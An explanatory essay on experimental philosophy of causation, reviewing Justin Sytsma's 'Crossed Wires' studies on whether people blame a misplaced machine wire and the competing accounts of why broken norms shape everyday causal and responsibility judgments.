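# Justin Sytsma's "Crossed Wires" and whether people blame artifacts for bad outcomes

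## The two-wire machine and the case against explaining causal judgment by blame

In *Crossed Wires* (2021), the philosopher Justin Sytsma found that when a part of a machine ends up where it is not supposed to be and the machine fails, people tend to blame that part and call it responsible for the failure, much as they call it the cause. Six studies with 1,492 participants suggest that people use these words in a broadly normative way, to say that something fell short of a standard, without implying moral wrongdoing.

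The paper, later published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, enters a dispute in experimental philosophy, which uses surveys and experiments to study how people apply everyday concepts. The concept here is causation, and the data are causal attributions, statements of the form "X caused Y". Almost any event depends on many things, but people single out only some of them as causes. A forest fire needs lightning, dry wood and oxygen, yet people say that the lightning caused it and leave out the oxygen. This selection follows a pattern that is partly to do with rules, though philosophers long regarded it as a distraction. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) recount in *Cause and Norm* that John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions and that we have no right to single one out. David Lewis, a leading theorist of causation, declined to discuss what he called "invidious discrimination"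 among causes.

### The pen case

The standard example is set in an imaginary philosophy department, where the receptionist keeps pens on the desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but faculty members are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take pens, and the receptionist keeps reminding the faculty not to. One Monday, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left.

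In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser gave participants this story and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that Smith or the assistant had caused the problem. The average rating was 5.2 for Smith and 2.8 for the assistant, although the receptionist would still have had a pen if either of them had not taken one.

This is the norm effect, in which people rate a factor that violates a norm as more of a cause than an equally necessary factor that follows the norm. The norm in the pen case is injunctive, a rule about what someone or something is supposed to do. A statistical norm, which is only what usually happens, cannot account for the result because Smith's behavior was as typical as the assistant's, as Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) point out in *The good, the bad, and the timely*.

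The natural explanation is that people blame Smith. It comes in several versions. Participants may confuse asking who caused the problem with asking who is to blame for it. They may think it misleading to name the assistant when everyone is looking for a culprit. Or, on the bias view, their wish to blame Smith may distort their causal judgment. The pen case cannot rule out any of these, since Smith both broke a rule and helped bring about something bad, so Hitchcock and Knobe wanted a story with a broken norm and no blame.

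### The Machine Case

Their first attempt still used a story about people but gave it a good outcome. A hospital intern needs two signatures before giving a patient a drug. The pharmacist signs after confirming that the drug is in stock. The attending doctor also signs, violating a hospital policy that forbids the drug for patients with kidney problems, and the patient recovers with no side effects. Nobody is to blame for a recovery, yet participants rated the doctor's decision as more of a cause of it than the pharmacist's, 3.9 against 2.5 on a seven-point scale. The result is suggestive, but both averages are below the midpoint, and a reader may well disapprove of the doctor's gamble however it turned out.

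The second story, the Machine Case, has no people in it. A machine will short-circuit if a black wire and a red wire both touch the battery at the same time, but not if only one of them does. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery, and the red wire is supposed to stay in another part of the machine. One day both wires touch the battery at once, and the machine short-circuits.

Each participant rated one of two statements from 1 ("disagree") to 7 ("agree"). One statement was that the red wire's contact with the battery caused the short circuit, and the other was that the black wire's contact did. The average rating was 4.9 for the red wire and 2.7 for the black wire. The 3,422 participants included 327 who reported being philosophy professors or holding a doctorate in philosophy. These philosophers also rated the red wire well above the black one, 5.3 against 3.5. Hitchcock and Knobe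 thought this made it much less plausible that people were simply confusing cause with blame, since trained philosophers should be able to distinguish the two.

The red wire violates a norm of proper functioning, a standard set by what a part or device was designed to do. Hitchcock and Knobe specify that this is not a moral norm.

A small later sample shows the same ordering. For *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gathered stories from 24 cognitive science papers to compare language models' judgments with people's, and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story. According to *Causal Stories*, the online listing of the results, 84% answered yes when asked whether the red wire caused the short circuit, compared with 52% for the black wire. When the question was whether "the fact that" a wire touched the battery caused the short circuit, yes answers fell to 72% for the red wire and 36%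 for the black. With only 25 answers per story, any one of these percentages could be off by fifteen or twenty points, but the gap between the wires is about as wide under both wordings, which is harder to attribute to chance. In a variant of the story, both wires move around inside the machine by design, and the red one is never supposed to touch the battery. This gives readers less reason to imagine that a careless electrician was behind the fault, yet 72% still said that the red wire caused the short circuit.

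### From the wires to a conclusion about blame

The argument that Hitchcock and Knobe drew from the case runs as follows:

1. People rate the misplaced red wire as more of a cause than the black wire, although the short circuit needed both.
2. Nobody can blame a wire.
3. So the norm effect can arise without blame.
4. The pen case shows the same effect, so blame is probably not what produces it there either.

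The last step assumes that the same explanation holds for professors and wires, which some psychologists deny. The second step has been disputed less. It is an instance of the agent assumption, which holds that responsibility and blame apply only to certain agents, and so not to artifacts (made things such as wires, tools or machines). Hitchcock and Knobe wrote that "no one could literally blame the red wire for the short circuit", but they said this because it seemed clear to them, and did not ask their participants.

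If people do blame the red wire, in whatever sense of the word, then the Machine Case no longer separates a broken norm from blame, and it is no better than the pen case for deciding between the two explanations. People's blaming the wire would also leave room for Sytsma's own proposal, the responsibility view, on which "X caused Y" partly expresses a normative judgment, much as "X is responsible for Y" does.

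### What if the red wire had stayed away?

Hitchcock and Knobe propose the counterfactual view, on which norm violations affect causal judgment by making people consider what would have happened without the violation. To find the cause of an outcome, people imagine changing something and ask whether the outcome would change too. They can't consider every possible change, so they consider only a few. When something abnormal has happened, they tend to imagine something more normal in its place.

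Some evidence for this tendency comes from a study that didn't ask about causes. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told participants about a Mr. Jones, who was killed on his way home from work by a truck driver who ran a red light. In one version Jones had left work early, and in the other he had taken an unusual route. Participants then completed the family's thought, "if only…". Those who read that he had left early mostly wished he had left at the regular time, while those who read about the unusual route mostly wished he had taken his regular one.

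The Machine Case has just two changes worth comparing.

| Situation | Touching the battery | Short circuit? | Wires out of place |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Both wires | Yes | One (red) |
| The red wire stays away | Black only | No | None |
| The black wire stays away | Red only | No | Two |

If the red wire had not touched the battery, the black wire alone would have touched it and the machine would have run. The machine is designed to work this way, so people imagine this easily, and because there is no short circuit in the imagined case, the red wire looks like a cause. If the black wire had not touched the battery, there would have been no short circuit either. This second "what if" is just as true of the machine as the first. But it asks people to imagine the red wire touching the battery when it isn't supposed to and the black wire not touching it when it is, which is stranger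 than what happened. On this account, most people never imagine this case, so they miss the black wire's equal contribution.

Joseph Halpern and Hitchcock later turned the idea into a formal model, which Morris, Phillips and colleagues summarize in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (2019). On this model, people judge a factor to be a cause only if they can imagine a world in which the outcome depended on it, and only if the world without that factor is more normal than the actual one. If two factors meet both conditions, people judge the one whose absence would make the world more normal to be more of a cause. The red wire meets both conditions, but the black wire fails the second because removing it adds a fault. Read strictly, the model implies that people should not call the black wire a cause. The average of 2.7 fits that prediction reasonably well. The 52% in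 the small sample fits it less well, and suggests that normality affects people's answers by degrees without preventing them from making the less normal comparison.

The view is attractive partly because it makes the norm effect sensible. For Hitchcock and Knobe, the point of naming a cause is to find a good place to intervene. Leaving the red wire on the battery and moving the black one elsewhere would prevent the short circuit, but the two wires may differ in how much current they can carry, and electricians working on different parts of the machine would have to coordinate to make sure that only one wire made contact. Restoring the original design avoids these problems. By the same reasoning, it is better to stop the professor from taking pens than to deprive the assistant of one. A single mechanism thus covers unusual events, moral offenses and malfunctions. The idea still has supporters.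 Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, also develop a theory on which people pick causes by simulating other ways things could have gone.

The agent assumption is needed for the case against the rival views, but not for the counterfactual view itself, since people could imagine the red wire back in its place and also blame it.

### Two senses of "cause"

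On one rival account, the two-senses view, broken norms change what people say about causes but may not always change what they think about causation. According to this view, "cause" can mean either causal contribution or moral responsibility, and people answer in the second sense when the question concerns an agent who broke a moral norm. The norm effect should then appear when people are asked about the agent but not when they are asked about the object the agent used, because nobody takes an object to be morally responsible.

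Samland and Waldmann (2016), in *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences*, found this pattern. In one of their stories, Tom has two gardeners, Alex and Benni, who jointly look after some of his plants. Tom reads that using more than one fertilizer can damage plants, and decides that both gardeners should use the same one. Alex applies it, but Benni applies a different one, and the plants they both tend dry up. Benni's violation affected judgments about which gardener caused the damage, but not judgments about which chemical did. The answers also changed if Benni had the sort of excuse that reduces blame, because he had picked up the wrong fertilizer by accident, had never heard about Tom's decision, or had believed a lie that Alex told about which one to use.

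The result was hard to explain on the counterfactual view. If participants undo the violation by imagining that Benni obeyed Tom, they also imagine the scene without the second chemical, so they should see the chemical as a cause too.

### Malfunctioning tools

Kominsky and Phillips (2019), in *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools*, defended the counterfactual view against this finding. Their earlier conference paper, *Causation and norms of proper functioning* (Phillips and Kominsky 2017), presents the reply with three experiments. They argue that people imagine changing parts of an event rather than all of it, so they can imagine Benni acting differently without considering how the chemical might have been different.

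To test this, they ran the gardener study again, but before the causal question they asked whether it was relevant to consider what each gardener, or each chemical, could have done differently. The causal answers matched Samland and Waldmann's, and the relevance answers followed a very similar pattern. Across participants, the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.65 for questions about the gardeners and a much weaker 0.28 for the chemicals.

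The second experiment included an object that could violate a norm. An academic department has a vending machine with three levers. Professor Smith pulls the red one, an administrative assistant pulls the black one, and later a student who needs a pencil for a test cannot get one. In one version, faculty members are not allowed to take pencils, and Smith knows it. In another, Smith breaks no rule and only wants an eraser, but the red lever is faulty and releases a broken pencil along with it. When Smith broke the rule, participants tended to pick out Smith as the cause but showed no such preference for the red lever. When the lever malfunctioned, this pattern reversed, as did their judgments about which alternatives were relevant.

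The faulty lever malfunctions often, and participants did not rate the malfunction as improbable, so a statistical norm cannot explain the result. They also did not think it was morally wrong for Smith to pull the lever. The analysis excluded about a third of the 403 participants because they failed the comprehension checks, though Phillips and Kominsky report that their main results hold under looser exclusion criteria.

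They concluded that the results count against the two-senses view, which explains judgments about the professor by moral responsibility but has no ready explanation for judgments about the lever. The counterfactual view explains both in the same way, and its economy is a fair point in its favor. But the argument assumes that participants could not have been thinking of the lever as responsible. This is the same agent assumption made about the wire, and the experiment did not test it, since it asked only what caused the problem and which alternatives were relevant.

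The third experiment tested whether the effect would appear when no norm was broken. Participants read the version in which everyone keeps the rules and every lever they pull works. Some then described how Smith might not have taken a pencil, some described how the red lever might not have released one, and the rest simply retold the story. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement that Smith caused the problem averaged 33 among those who had imagined Smith acting differently and 18 among those who had only retold the story. For the lever, imagining it behaving differently raised the average from about 9 to 20. Imagining alternatives therefore affected causal judgments, mainly about whatever participants had imagined acting differently. All the averages stayed well below the midpoint, so participants on average still did not agree that Smith or the lever had caused the problem.

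### Balls that seem alive

All these studies use written stories, in which a professor and a lever differ in many ways. *Causal Reasoning Across Agents and Objects*, by Gonzalez, Gerstenberg and Phillips, instead used animated films that differed in little more than whether an object seemed alive.

In their first experiment, one billiard ball struck another, which then either dropped into a pocket or missed. In half of the films, the first ball approached along a path that made it look purposeful; in the rest, it rolled as an ordinary ball would. After the collision, the second ball moved the same way however the first had approached. On average, participants rated the purposeful ball 87 out of 100 for how alive it seemed, and the other 34. Yet looking alive made no detectable difference to how much participants thought the first ball had caused the outcome. Their causal judgments depended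 on whether it had changed where the second ball ended up.

The second experiment varied whether a ball seemed alive. All participants judged the same film, in which a ball rolls toward a tower of blocks, a second ball strikes the first from behind, and the tower falls, as it would have without the second ball. Participants who had earlier watched the second ball chase and play rated it as more of a cause than those who had only seen it bounce around. They were also more inclined to agree that the tower would have stood without it (51 against 30), and this difference statistically accounted for part of the difference in causal ratings.

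The third experiment added norms, and its results are less clear. When participants learned that the pink ball's job was to guard the tower, and the pink ball then struck the ball rolling toward it, they rated the pink ball as much more of a cause than a lifeless ball in the same position. In another case, the green ball was said to want to protect its own tower. When it did the striking, participants rated it no higher than a lifeless ball. Yet a separate group agreed about equally in the two cases that the tower would have stood if the ball had moved differently (71 for the guard, 63 for the owner, 35 for a lifeless ball). If the causal ratings depended on this counterfactual judgment, the owner should have scored well above the lifeless ball. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that participants took the owner to have failed to avoid a collision it never intended. That may be right, but an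 explanation based on intention fits the idea that people are judging responsibility at least as well as it fits the counterfactual view.

Gonzalez and colleagues also assumed that the norms they were studying apply only to animate agents, so they never gave their lifeless balls a function or a proper place, whereas the red wire in the Machine Case has both.

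## Sytsma's view that "cause" carries a judgment of responsibility

In *Two types of typicality*, Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012) proposed that when people say someone caused an outcome, they typically mean something closer to "is responsible for it". They rejected the assumption, shared by the counterfactual, bias and two-senses views, that people have a purely descriptive idea of causation, concerned only with what brought about what. Each of those views adds an explanation of why broken rules still affect people's answers.

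On the responsibility view, someone who says that Professor Smith caused the pen shortage means that Smith both contributed to it and is answerable for it. The assistant contributed just as much but is not answerable, so people who rate Smith higher as a cause are using the word "cause" correctly. Similarly, someone can call one death a murder and another an accident without being mistaken about how either victim died.

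Sytsma and colleagues hold that the main everyday use of "cause" includes a normative element, whereas the two-senses view treats responsibility as a second meaning of the word. In 2012 they limited this claim to judgments about agents. They derived two predictions from it that contradicted what the main participants in the debate believed, rather than trying to establish it directly.

### "Everybody was doing it"

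Hitchcock and Knobe, among others, held that people rate someone as more of a cause of an outcome when that person breaks a rule (an injunctive norm) and also when they act unusually (departing from a statistical norm). This fits the counterfactual view well, because people can imagine a more usual action as easily as a more obedient one. On the responsibility view, breaking a rule should raise causal ratings because it usually makes a person more responsible for what follows. Acting unusually should matter only where it affects responsibility, and it may even lower the rating.

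An action can be unusual for a group but usual for the person who does it. For example, 90% of the philosophy professors at a university might almost never smoke during seminar breaks, while Professor Madeup almost always does. Sytsma and colleagues predicted that other people's habits would not affect causal ratings, since "everybody was doing it" may explain what someone did but does not excuse it. They expected a person's own habit of acting that way to raise the ratings, the opposite of what their opponents would predict. If two jaywalkers each bring about an accident, the one who jaywalks habitually seems more blameworthy, because the habit made an eventual accident more likely. This reasoning applies only when the person could be expected to know that harm might result.

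Sytsma and colleagues tested both predictions on the pen case. Some earlier evidence suggested that other people's habits matter, but it came from comparing two studies in different countries, one with only 18 participants. Sytsma and colleagues gave 151 people versions in which taking pens was usual or unusual for faculty members or for assistants, and found no significant effect on causal ratings. They thought the rule against faculty taking pens might be hiding an effect, so they removed it and tested another 183 people. Characters who did what was usual in their group received almost the same average rating as those who did not.

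The characters' own habits did affect causal ratings. In one study, Smith was forbidden to take pens and the assistant, now named John, was allowed to. When Smith rarely took pens and John took them almost every time he passed the desk, the 216 participants rated John as significantly more of a cause than Smith, so the habit outweighed the rule. When the story had no rule, 167 other participants also gave higher ratings to characters who were doing what they usually did.

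The story was flawed because the two characters take pens in the morning and the shortage comes later in the day, so readers might assume that a habitual pen-taker had taken several more by then. Sytsma and colleagues removed the delay, and 198 participants still rated habitual pen-takers higher. In a final study, 760 people each read one of 16 versions that described both kinds of habit, and again only the characters' own habits affected the ratings.

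Participants gave an action a higher causal rating when it was habitual for the person, even though a habitual action is more normal for that person. This is harder to explain on the counterfactual view than the finding that other people's habits had no effect, which might only mean that participants paid little attention to those habits. However, all six studies used versions of a single story.

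Livengood, Sytsma and Rose use a different story in *Following the FAD*. A company's computer crashes if two people are logged in at once, so the company allows employees to log in only from the ground floor. Lauren logs in from there at the same moment that Jane logs in from the second floor, and the system crashes. People are more likely to say that Jane caused the crash, but a theory based only on how events depend on one another, such as Halpern and Judea Pearl's, counts both women as causes. Halpern and Hitchcock's later model does better because it includes normality. Livengood and colleagues argue that such models would match people's judgments in this case if they dropped typicality and focused on injunctive norms. Their proposal still relies on imagined alternatives, so this part of the dispute is about which norms matter.

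### Asking about responsibility directly

The 2012 predictions relied on the researchers' own sense of who was more responsible. If other people judged responsibility differently, the causal ratings would no longer support the view. Sytsma (2020), in *Causation, Responsibility, and Typicality*, therefore gave about 340 people eight versions of the pen case and asked how strongly they agreed that Smith, or the assistant, "is responsible for the problem".

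When the story described other people's habits, those habits had no detectable effect on ratings of Smith, while breaking the rule accounted for about 17% of the variation. When it described Smith's own habits, his habits accounted for 14% of the variation and breaking the rule for about 7%. Sytsma had found the same pattern in earlier causal ratings. When Sytsma compared the new answers with those ratings, the choice between "caused" and "is responsible for" always accounted for less than 1% of the variation, and the difference was never statistically significant.

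In a second study, about 260 people read about Lauren and Jane and then answered the responsibility question. The two wordings again gave similar results, but this time personal habits had no detectable effect under either. The responsibility view can allow for this, because participants do not think Lauren knows about the fault, and logging in often is not reckless for someone who has no reason to expect a crash. But the finding suggests that the result about habitual pen-takers holds only in some situations.

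Similar ratings do not show that the two phrases mean the same thing. People might first decide what caused an outcome and then base their judgment of responsibility on that, so anything that affected the first judgment would also affect the second. Sytsma leaves open how the two judgments are related, and mentions an experiment by Grinfeld and colleagues in which they diverged. That experiment was in Hebrew, whereas Sytsma's claim is primarily about English. Its two questions also differed in more than the key word, since one concerned a candidate's responsibility for passing or failing an exam and the other concerned how far the candidate's studying had caused the result.

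In *The Responsibility Account*, Sytsma (2021) used another method, asking participants in two preregistered studies to rank statements that each combined a causal attribution with a normative one. Sytsma presents the results as further support for the view.

### The trolley switch

In most of these stories, the person who breaks the rule is also the one who seems responsible, so both views predict a higher causal rating for that person. Sytsma and Livengood (2021), in *Causal Attributions and the Trolley Problem*, used a case where the two views make different predictions. A runaway trolley is about to kill several people, and an agent can flip a switch to send it down another track, where it will kill one person. People judge that she ought to flip the switch, but they judge her more responsible for the outcome if she flips it than if she does nothing.

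On the counterfactual view, doing nothing is the violation, so people who read that she did nothing should imagine her flipping the switch, see that the outcome would have been different, and rate her as more of a cause. But participants were more likely to say that she caused the outcome when she flipped the switch, as the responsibility view predicts.

Counterfactual theorists could reply that flipping the switch is abnormal, even if it is right, because it is an action and doing nothing is not. Livengood and colleagues describe an earlier theory in which Hitchcock suggested that we tend to treat a person's not moving as the default and a voluntary movement as a departure from it. But a theory that can count either choice as abnormal could fit either result, and Livengood and colleagues warn that choosing defaults too freely would let Hitchcock's theory support opposite conclusions about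 the same case.

### From people to machine parts

Sytsma later extended the view to artifacts, holding that when a part violates a norm of proper functioning, as the red wire does in the Machine Case, people apply the same normative concept to it as to Professor Smith. Sytsma also cites research suggesting that people tend to see all of nature in terms of agency, including things that philosophers would not consider agents.

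Unusual behavior may matter more for machine parts than for people. A professor can act out of character without breaking any rule, but a part that behaves unusually is probably not working as designed. Sytsma suggests that people may therefore treat a part's unusual behavior as a breach of its design.

This is plausible, but it makes the view harder to test on machines. If people named a rare event inside a machine as the cause of a failure, a counterfactual theorist could explain their answer by the event's rarity, and Sytsma could explain it by the implied breach of design. The faulty vending-machine lever, whose malfunctions were not rare, does not decide between the two views either, since both can explain that result by the lever's failure to work as designed.

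### Speeding drivers and silly rules

The psychologist Mark Alicke is the leading proponent of the bias view, on which people exaggerate a norm-breaker's causal role to justify their wish to blame. Both this view and the responsibility view predict that causal ratings will follow normative judgments, but on the bias view this is a mistake. If Alicke is right, philosophers should ignore ordinary causal judgments when they test theories of causation. On Sytsma's view, those judgments are sound, but the theories are not about the ordinary concept.

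One way to choose between the views is to look at features that have no proper bearing on responsibility, such as a person's general character. These should affect causal ratings if the ratings express a bias, but not if people are applying a normative concept correctly. In 1992, Alicke told participants about a driver who hit another car while speeding home. They rated him as more of a cause if he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for them.

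In *The Character of Causation*, Sytsma (2019) revisited this evidence and found that character had no effect on its own. In the driving story, participants also thought the two drivers differed in driving ability, which does bear on responsibility for a crash. In another scenario, information about character affected causal ratings by changing whether people thought the agent knew the likely result of her action and wanted it to happen. Knowledge and desire each had a separate effect on the ratings.

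*Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) offers the strongest evidence for the bias view. Sytsma had written that the responsibility view requires a connection between the norm-breaking action and the outcome, so Güver and Kneer invented rules whose violation had no such connection. In one story, Mark is smoking at a festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches colored powder over the crowd. Neither knows the powder is combustible. Mark's cigarette ignites it, and several people are hurt. Depending on the version, Mark breaks no rule, breaks a ban on smoking, breaks a ban on going topless, or fails to wear the green cap that everyone was asked to wear for a world-record attempt.

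In a second story, Mark leaves trash bags outside his building, and sparks from a construction crew's saw set them on fire. He may have ignored a ban on leaving things near entrances, used gray bags when the city required blue ones, or failed to tie the bags with a special sailor's knot.

In one design, different people read different versions. In the other, each participant saw the version with no broken rule beside one of the others. The table shows how much breaking each rule raised Mark's causal rating, in Cohen's *d*, which measures a difference against the spread of the ratings. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

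| Rule broken | Festival, separate readers | Festival, side by side | Trash bags, separate readers | Trash bags, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant (smoking; blocking entrances) | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| Irrelevant (dress code; bag color) | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Silly (green cap; sailor's knot) | 0.45 | −0.04 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

A missing cap raised Mark's causal rating even though it had nothing to do with the fire. The irrelevant and silly rules did not significantly change how much participants thought he knew about or wanted the injuries, so the inferences Sytsma found in the study of character cannot explain the effect. When participants saw both versions together, most gave them the same causal rating, which suggests that they did not consider the cap or the color of the bags relevant.

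Breaking a silly rule might still make an accident seem more foreseeable. Two further experiments, with 960 and 680 participants, tested this by asking some of them how foreseeable any injuries were before revealing that an accident had happened. The irrelevant and silly rules made no detectable difference to their answers. But once the same participants learned of the accident, these rules raised their causal ratings by 0.57 to 0.81. Güver and Kneer had already reported three of the five experiments in *Causation, Foreseeability, and Norms*, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

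They did not test the explanation that readers took Mark to be a careless person. Sytsma's finding about driving ability makes this worth checking, but if readers took a missing cap as a sign of carelessness, they should also have done so when they saw the two versions together.

The results are also a problem for the counterfactual view. If Mark had worn the cap and still smoked, the powder would have caught fire anyway, so imagining him following the rule gives no reason to call him the cause. Güver and Kneer treat this evidence as preliminary because they did not ask whether participants thought following the rule would have made a difference.

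### Bias or meaning

Among separate readers, the silly rules raised ratings of blame and moral responsibility along with causal ratings. The experiments therefore leave the link between "cause" and "responsible" intact, but they challenge Sytsma's further claim that people apply the concept appropriately. A prejudiced jury can wrongly call a defendant guilty without misunderstanding the word "guilty". Similarly, people might wrongly hold Mark responsible and then express that judgment accurately by calling him the cause. Güver and Kneer reject a version of the responsibility view that treats any influence on responsibility as a legitimate influence on causal judgment. They find it too permissive because it would also accept prejudice about race or gender. But Sytsma could still claim that "cause" carries a judgment of responsibility without calling every use of the word justified.

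The effect of relevant rules is harder for the bias view to explain. Even with the two versions side by side, about two thirds of participants in the festival story and nearly 60% in the trash-bag story gave different causal ratings when Mark had broken a relevant rule. If the norm effect were simply a mistake, it should have shrunk much further. Güver and Kneer reply that some biases survive reflection, citing people who still choose differently when the same risk is described as lives saved or lives lost. They also accept that the result could fit a weaker responsibility view, on which breaking a relevant rule can legitimately increase responsibility by itself.

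It is also unclear how much imagined alternatives contribute to causal judgments. *Resituating the Relevance of Alternatives for Attributions* (Sytsma, 2023) discusses an experiment by Phillips and colleagues in which describing what an agent could have done differently affected causal ratings much as changing the morality of the action did. This result is compatible with the responsibility view, since people may consider alternatives when deciding who is responsible. In one of Sytsma's own analyses, the best-fitting model was one in which judgments of wrongness affected responsibility ratings, which in turn affected causal ratings.

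Other critics object to the method. *Poisoned Babies, Shot Fathers, and Ruined Experiments*, a reply to work by Livengood and Sytsma on causal chains, argues that participants can easily confuse causality with responsibility when a story involves both. If the responsibility view is right, responsibility is part of what many participants mean by "cause", so they are not confusing the two.

When a person in a story breaks a rule, it is hard to tell whether readers call him the cause because they hold him responsible or because they dislike him. Güver and Kneer set aside norms of proper functioning, and all their stories are about a person, Mark. A story about a misplaced wire avoids this problem because a wire has no character to disapprove of.

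## Do people blame the wire, and in what sense?

Hitchcock and Knobe thought it obvious that nobody could blame the red wire, so they did not ask. Sytsma asked in six studies of the Machine Case and found the same norm effect for "responsible" and "blame" as for "cause". Participants held the misplaced red wire more responsible for the short circuit than the black one, and blamed it more. They also tended to agree that the red wire was responsible and to blame. The difference between the wires alone would not show this agreement, because people can reject two statements and still reject one more firmly, as participants on average did in the hospital story.

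This removes the second step of the argument from the Machine Case, which is that nobody can blame a wire. Without that step, the argument gives no reason to think that blame plays no part in the pen case.

The counterfactual view also allows for people to blame the wire, so their doing so wouldn't show that blame produces the norm effect. The bias view is again a possible explanation, but its supporters would have to explain why anyone would distort a causal judgment in order to blame a wire.

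Hitchcock and Knobe could repair their argument by claiming only that nobody can *morally* blame a wire. Sytsma could accept that claim, since *Crossed Wires* concludes that participants were not using the words in a distinctively moral way. The repaired argument would show that the norm effect can arise without moral blame. That would still count against the two-senses view, which explains the effect by judgments of moral responsibility, but not against the responsibility view, which requires only a broadly normative judgment.

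### Concepts and words

Sytsma's answer changed slightly between two versions of the paper. In the 2020 version, which reported five studies with 1,393 participants, Sytsma concluded that people were "applying" broadly normative concepts to the wire. In the 2021 version, Sytsma added a study with 99 participants and described people as "using these terms" in a broadly normative way. The later wording remained when *The Journal of Philosophy* published the paper in 2022.

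The later claim is more cautious because it is only about how people use the words, which is closer to what a survey can record. Participants agree or disagree with sentences, and the same answers fit several accounts of the concepts behind them. People might have one broad concept of responsibility that covers both professors and wires. They might have two, a moral one for people and a thinner one for machine parts. Or they might have only a moral concept and stretch the word "responsible" to cover a wire.

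Hitchcock and Knobe's own evidence is that people agree with a sentence containing the word "caused". To answer them, Sytsma only needs to establish that people use "blame" in much the same way in the same story, because then the story can't show that people's use of "caused" has nothing to do with blame.

### Three readings of "the wire is to blame"

On a purely causal reading, the sentence means only that the wire caused the short circuit. Philosophers call this causal responsibility and distinguish it from being answerable for an outcome. Portmore (2019), in *A Comprehensive Account of Blame*, gives the example of someone who passes on a virus before having any symptoms. That person is causally responsible for spreading it but not accountable, because they did not know they were infected.

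On a broadly normative reading, the sentence means that the wire brought about the short circuit by failing to meet a standard, in this case the machine's design. This is a criticism, but the kind a mechanic makes by calling a worn belt the culprit.

On a moral reading, the wire did wrong and deserves reproach. Portmore defines blaming people as feeling disapproval of them or disappointment in them while it seems to you that they deserve to feel guilt, regret or remorse for violating a legitimate demand. A wire can't feel any of those emotions, which helps explain why the moral reading sounds absurd.

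Portmore's definition covers more than moral failings. People blame themselves for poor athletic performance, and a Mafioso can blame an associate for informing on the others even if informing was the right thing to do. But the athlete and the informer can both feel regret. Portmore also distinguishes violating a demand from falling short of a standard. Portmore's prose falls short of Oscar Wilde's, but nobody is entitled to demand such elegance from an academic philosopher, so nobody can rightly blame Portmore for lacking it.

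The red wire has fallen short of a standard, but it makes little sense to demand anything of a wire. If Portmore is right, people who say the wire is to blame mean either that it caused the outcome, a sense of blame Portmore recognizes and sets aside, or something weaker than blame proper. Sytsma can reply that he was asking how people ordinarily use the word, and that many evidently use it for wires.

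### Telling the readings apart

To separate the moral reading from the other two, researchers could ask participants whether the wire did anything morally wrong and whether it deserves reproach. Someone who blames the wire but answers no to both questions is not morally condemning it. A moral reading is already unlikely because the only rule in the story is about where a part belongs.

The causal reading, on which "responsible" means no more than "the cause", is harder to rule out. On the counterfactual view, norms affect which factor people regard as the cause. Participants who read "responsible" causally would then still have rated the red wire higher, even though the two wires contribute equally to the short circuit. The higher ratings therefore don't establish that "responsible" itself expresses a norm.

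Some researchers do treat the two words this way. In *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020) treat asking how responsible someone is for an outcome as similar to asking how far that person caused it, and note that studies using either question have found parallel effects. *Being implicated*, a philosophical paper on when guilt and indignation over outcomes are fitting, accepts that normative expectations shape what we think of as causes, for inanimate mechanisms as well as people. But it holds that these expectations "fall short of judgments about responsibility for outcomes". Someone who takes this position would expect the ratings in *Crossed Wires* but draw no conclusion about blame from them.

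Sytsma doubts that ordinary speakers distinguish causal from moral responsibility. He thinks they mainly use "responsible" in a way that is normative but not necessarily moral. Part of the evidence comes from *Mutual entailment between causation and responsibility*, in which Sytsma, Willemsen and Reuter (2023) searched the Corpus of Contemporary American English and found 67,355 uses of "responsible". Only 134 of these were "morally responsible" and 4 were "causally responsible". The phrase "causal responsibility" appeared 32 times, and nearly all uses of either causal phrase came from academic writing.

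These counts show that the vocabulary belongs to philosophers. Sytsma and colleagues acknowledge that the counts don't show that other people lack the concepts. English speakers seldom say "financial bank", but they know the difference between a bank that lends money and the bank of a river.

If norms affect causal thinking in general, they should also affect judgments that people express with more specific causal verbs than "cause." In *Cause, ‘Cause’, and Norm*, Schwenkler and Sievers tested this by rewriting the pen case to say only that Professor Smith and an assistant each went to look for a pen, leaving readers to infer who took one. On a seven-point scale, agreement that Smith "caused the problem" averaged 5.32 when he was not allowed to take pens and 3.70 when he was. Agreement that he "took a pen" was about the same in both versions, at 5.82 and 5.97.

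The comparison is imperfect, because the shortage depends on both people and Smith's taking a pen depends only on Smith. Schwenkler and Sievers concede that the counterfactual view might therefore predict no effect for "took". They also excluded 55 of the 126 participants for failing a comprehension check. In further experiments with other verbs, the norm effect often disappeared, but it remained where the verb had a negative tone. They conclude that people most often use "cause" to assign responsibility, which fits Sytsma's view. Their work also suggests a simple addition to the Machine Case. Researchers could describe the machine without saying which wire made contact, and ask whether participants' judgments about what touched the battery depend on what was supposed to touch it.

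### "John caused it, but I'm not saying he is responsible"

Most philosophers hold that someone must have caused an outcome to be responsible for it, but that causing it isn't enough to make them responsible. Sytsma and colleagues used a cancellability test to see whether ordinary speakers agree that causing an outcome isn't enough. In this test, a speaker makes a statement and then denies something it seems to convey. If the denial sounds contradictory, what was denied is probably part of what the words mean. For example, it sounds contradictory to say that Tom is a bachelor but that this doesn't mean he is unmarried, because being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means.

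In Study 1, 71 people read sentences by a speaker named Sally and rated whether she contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes"). When Sally said that someone was responsible for a bad outcome, such as a deleted file, but that she was not saying he caused it, the average rating was 6.85. When she said that he caused it but that she was not saying he was responsible, the average was 6.57.

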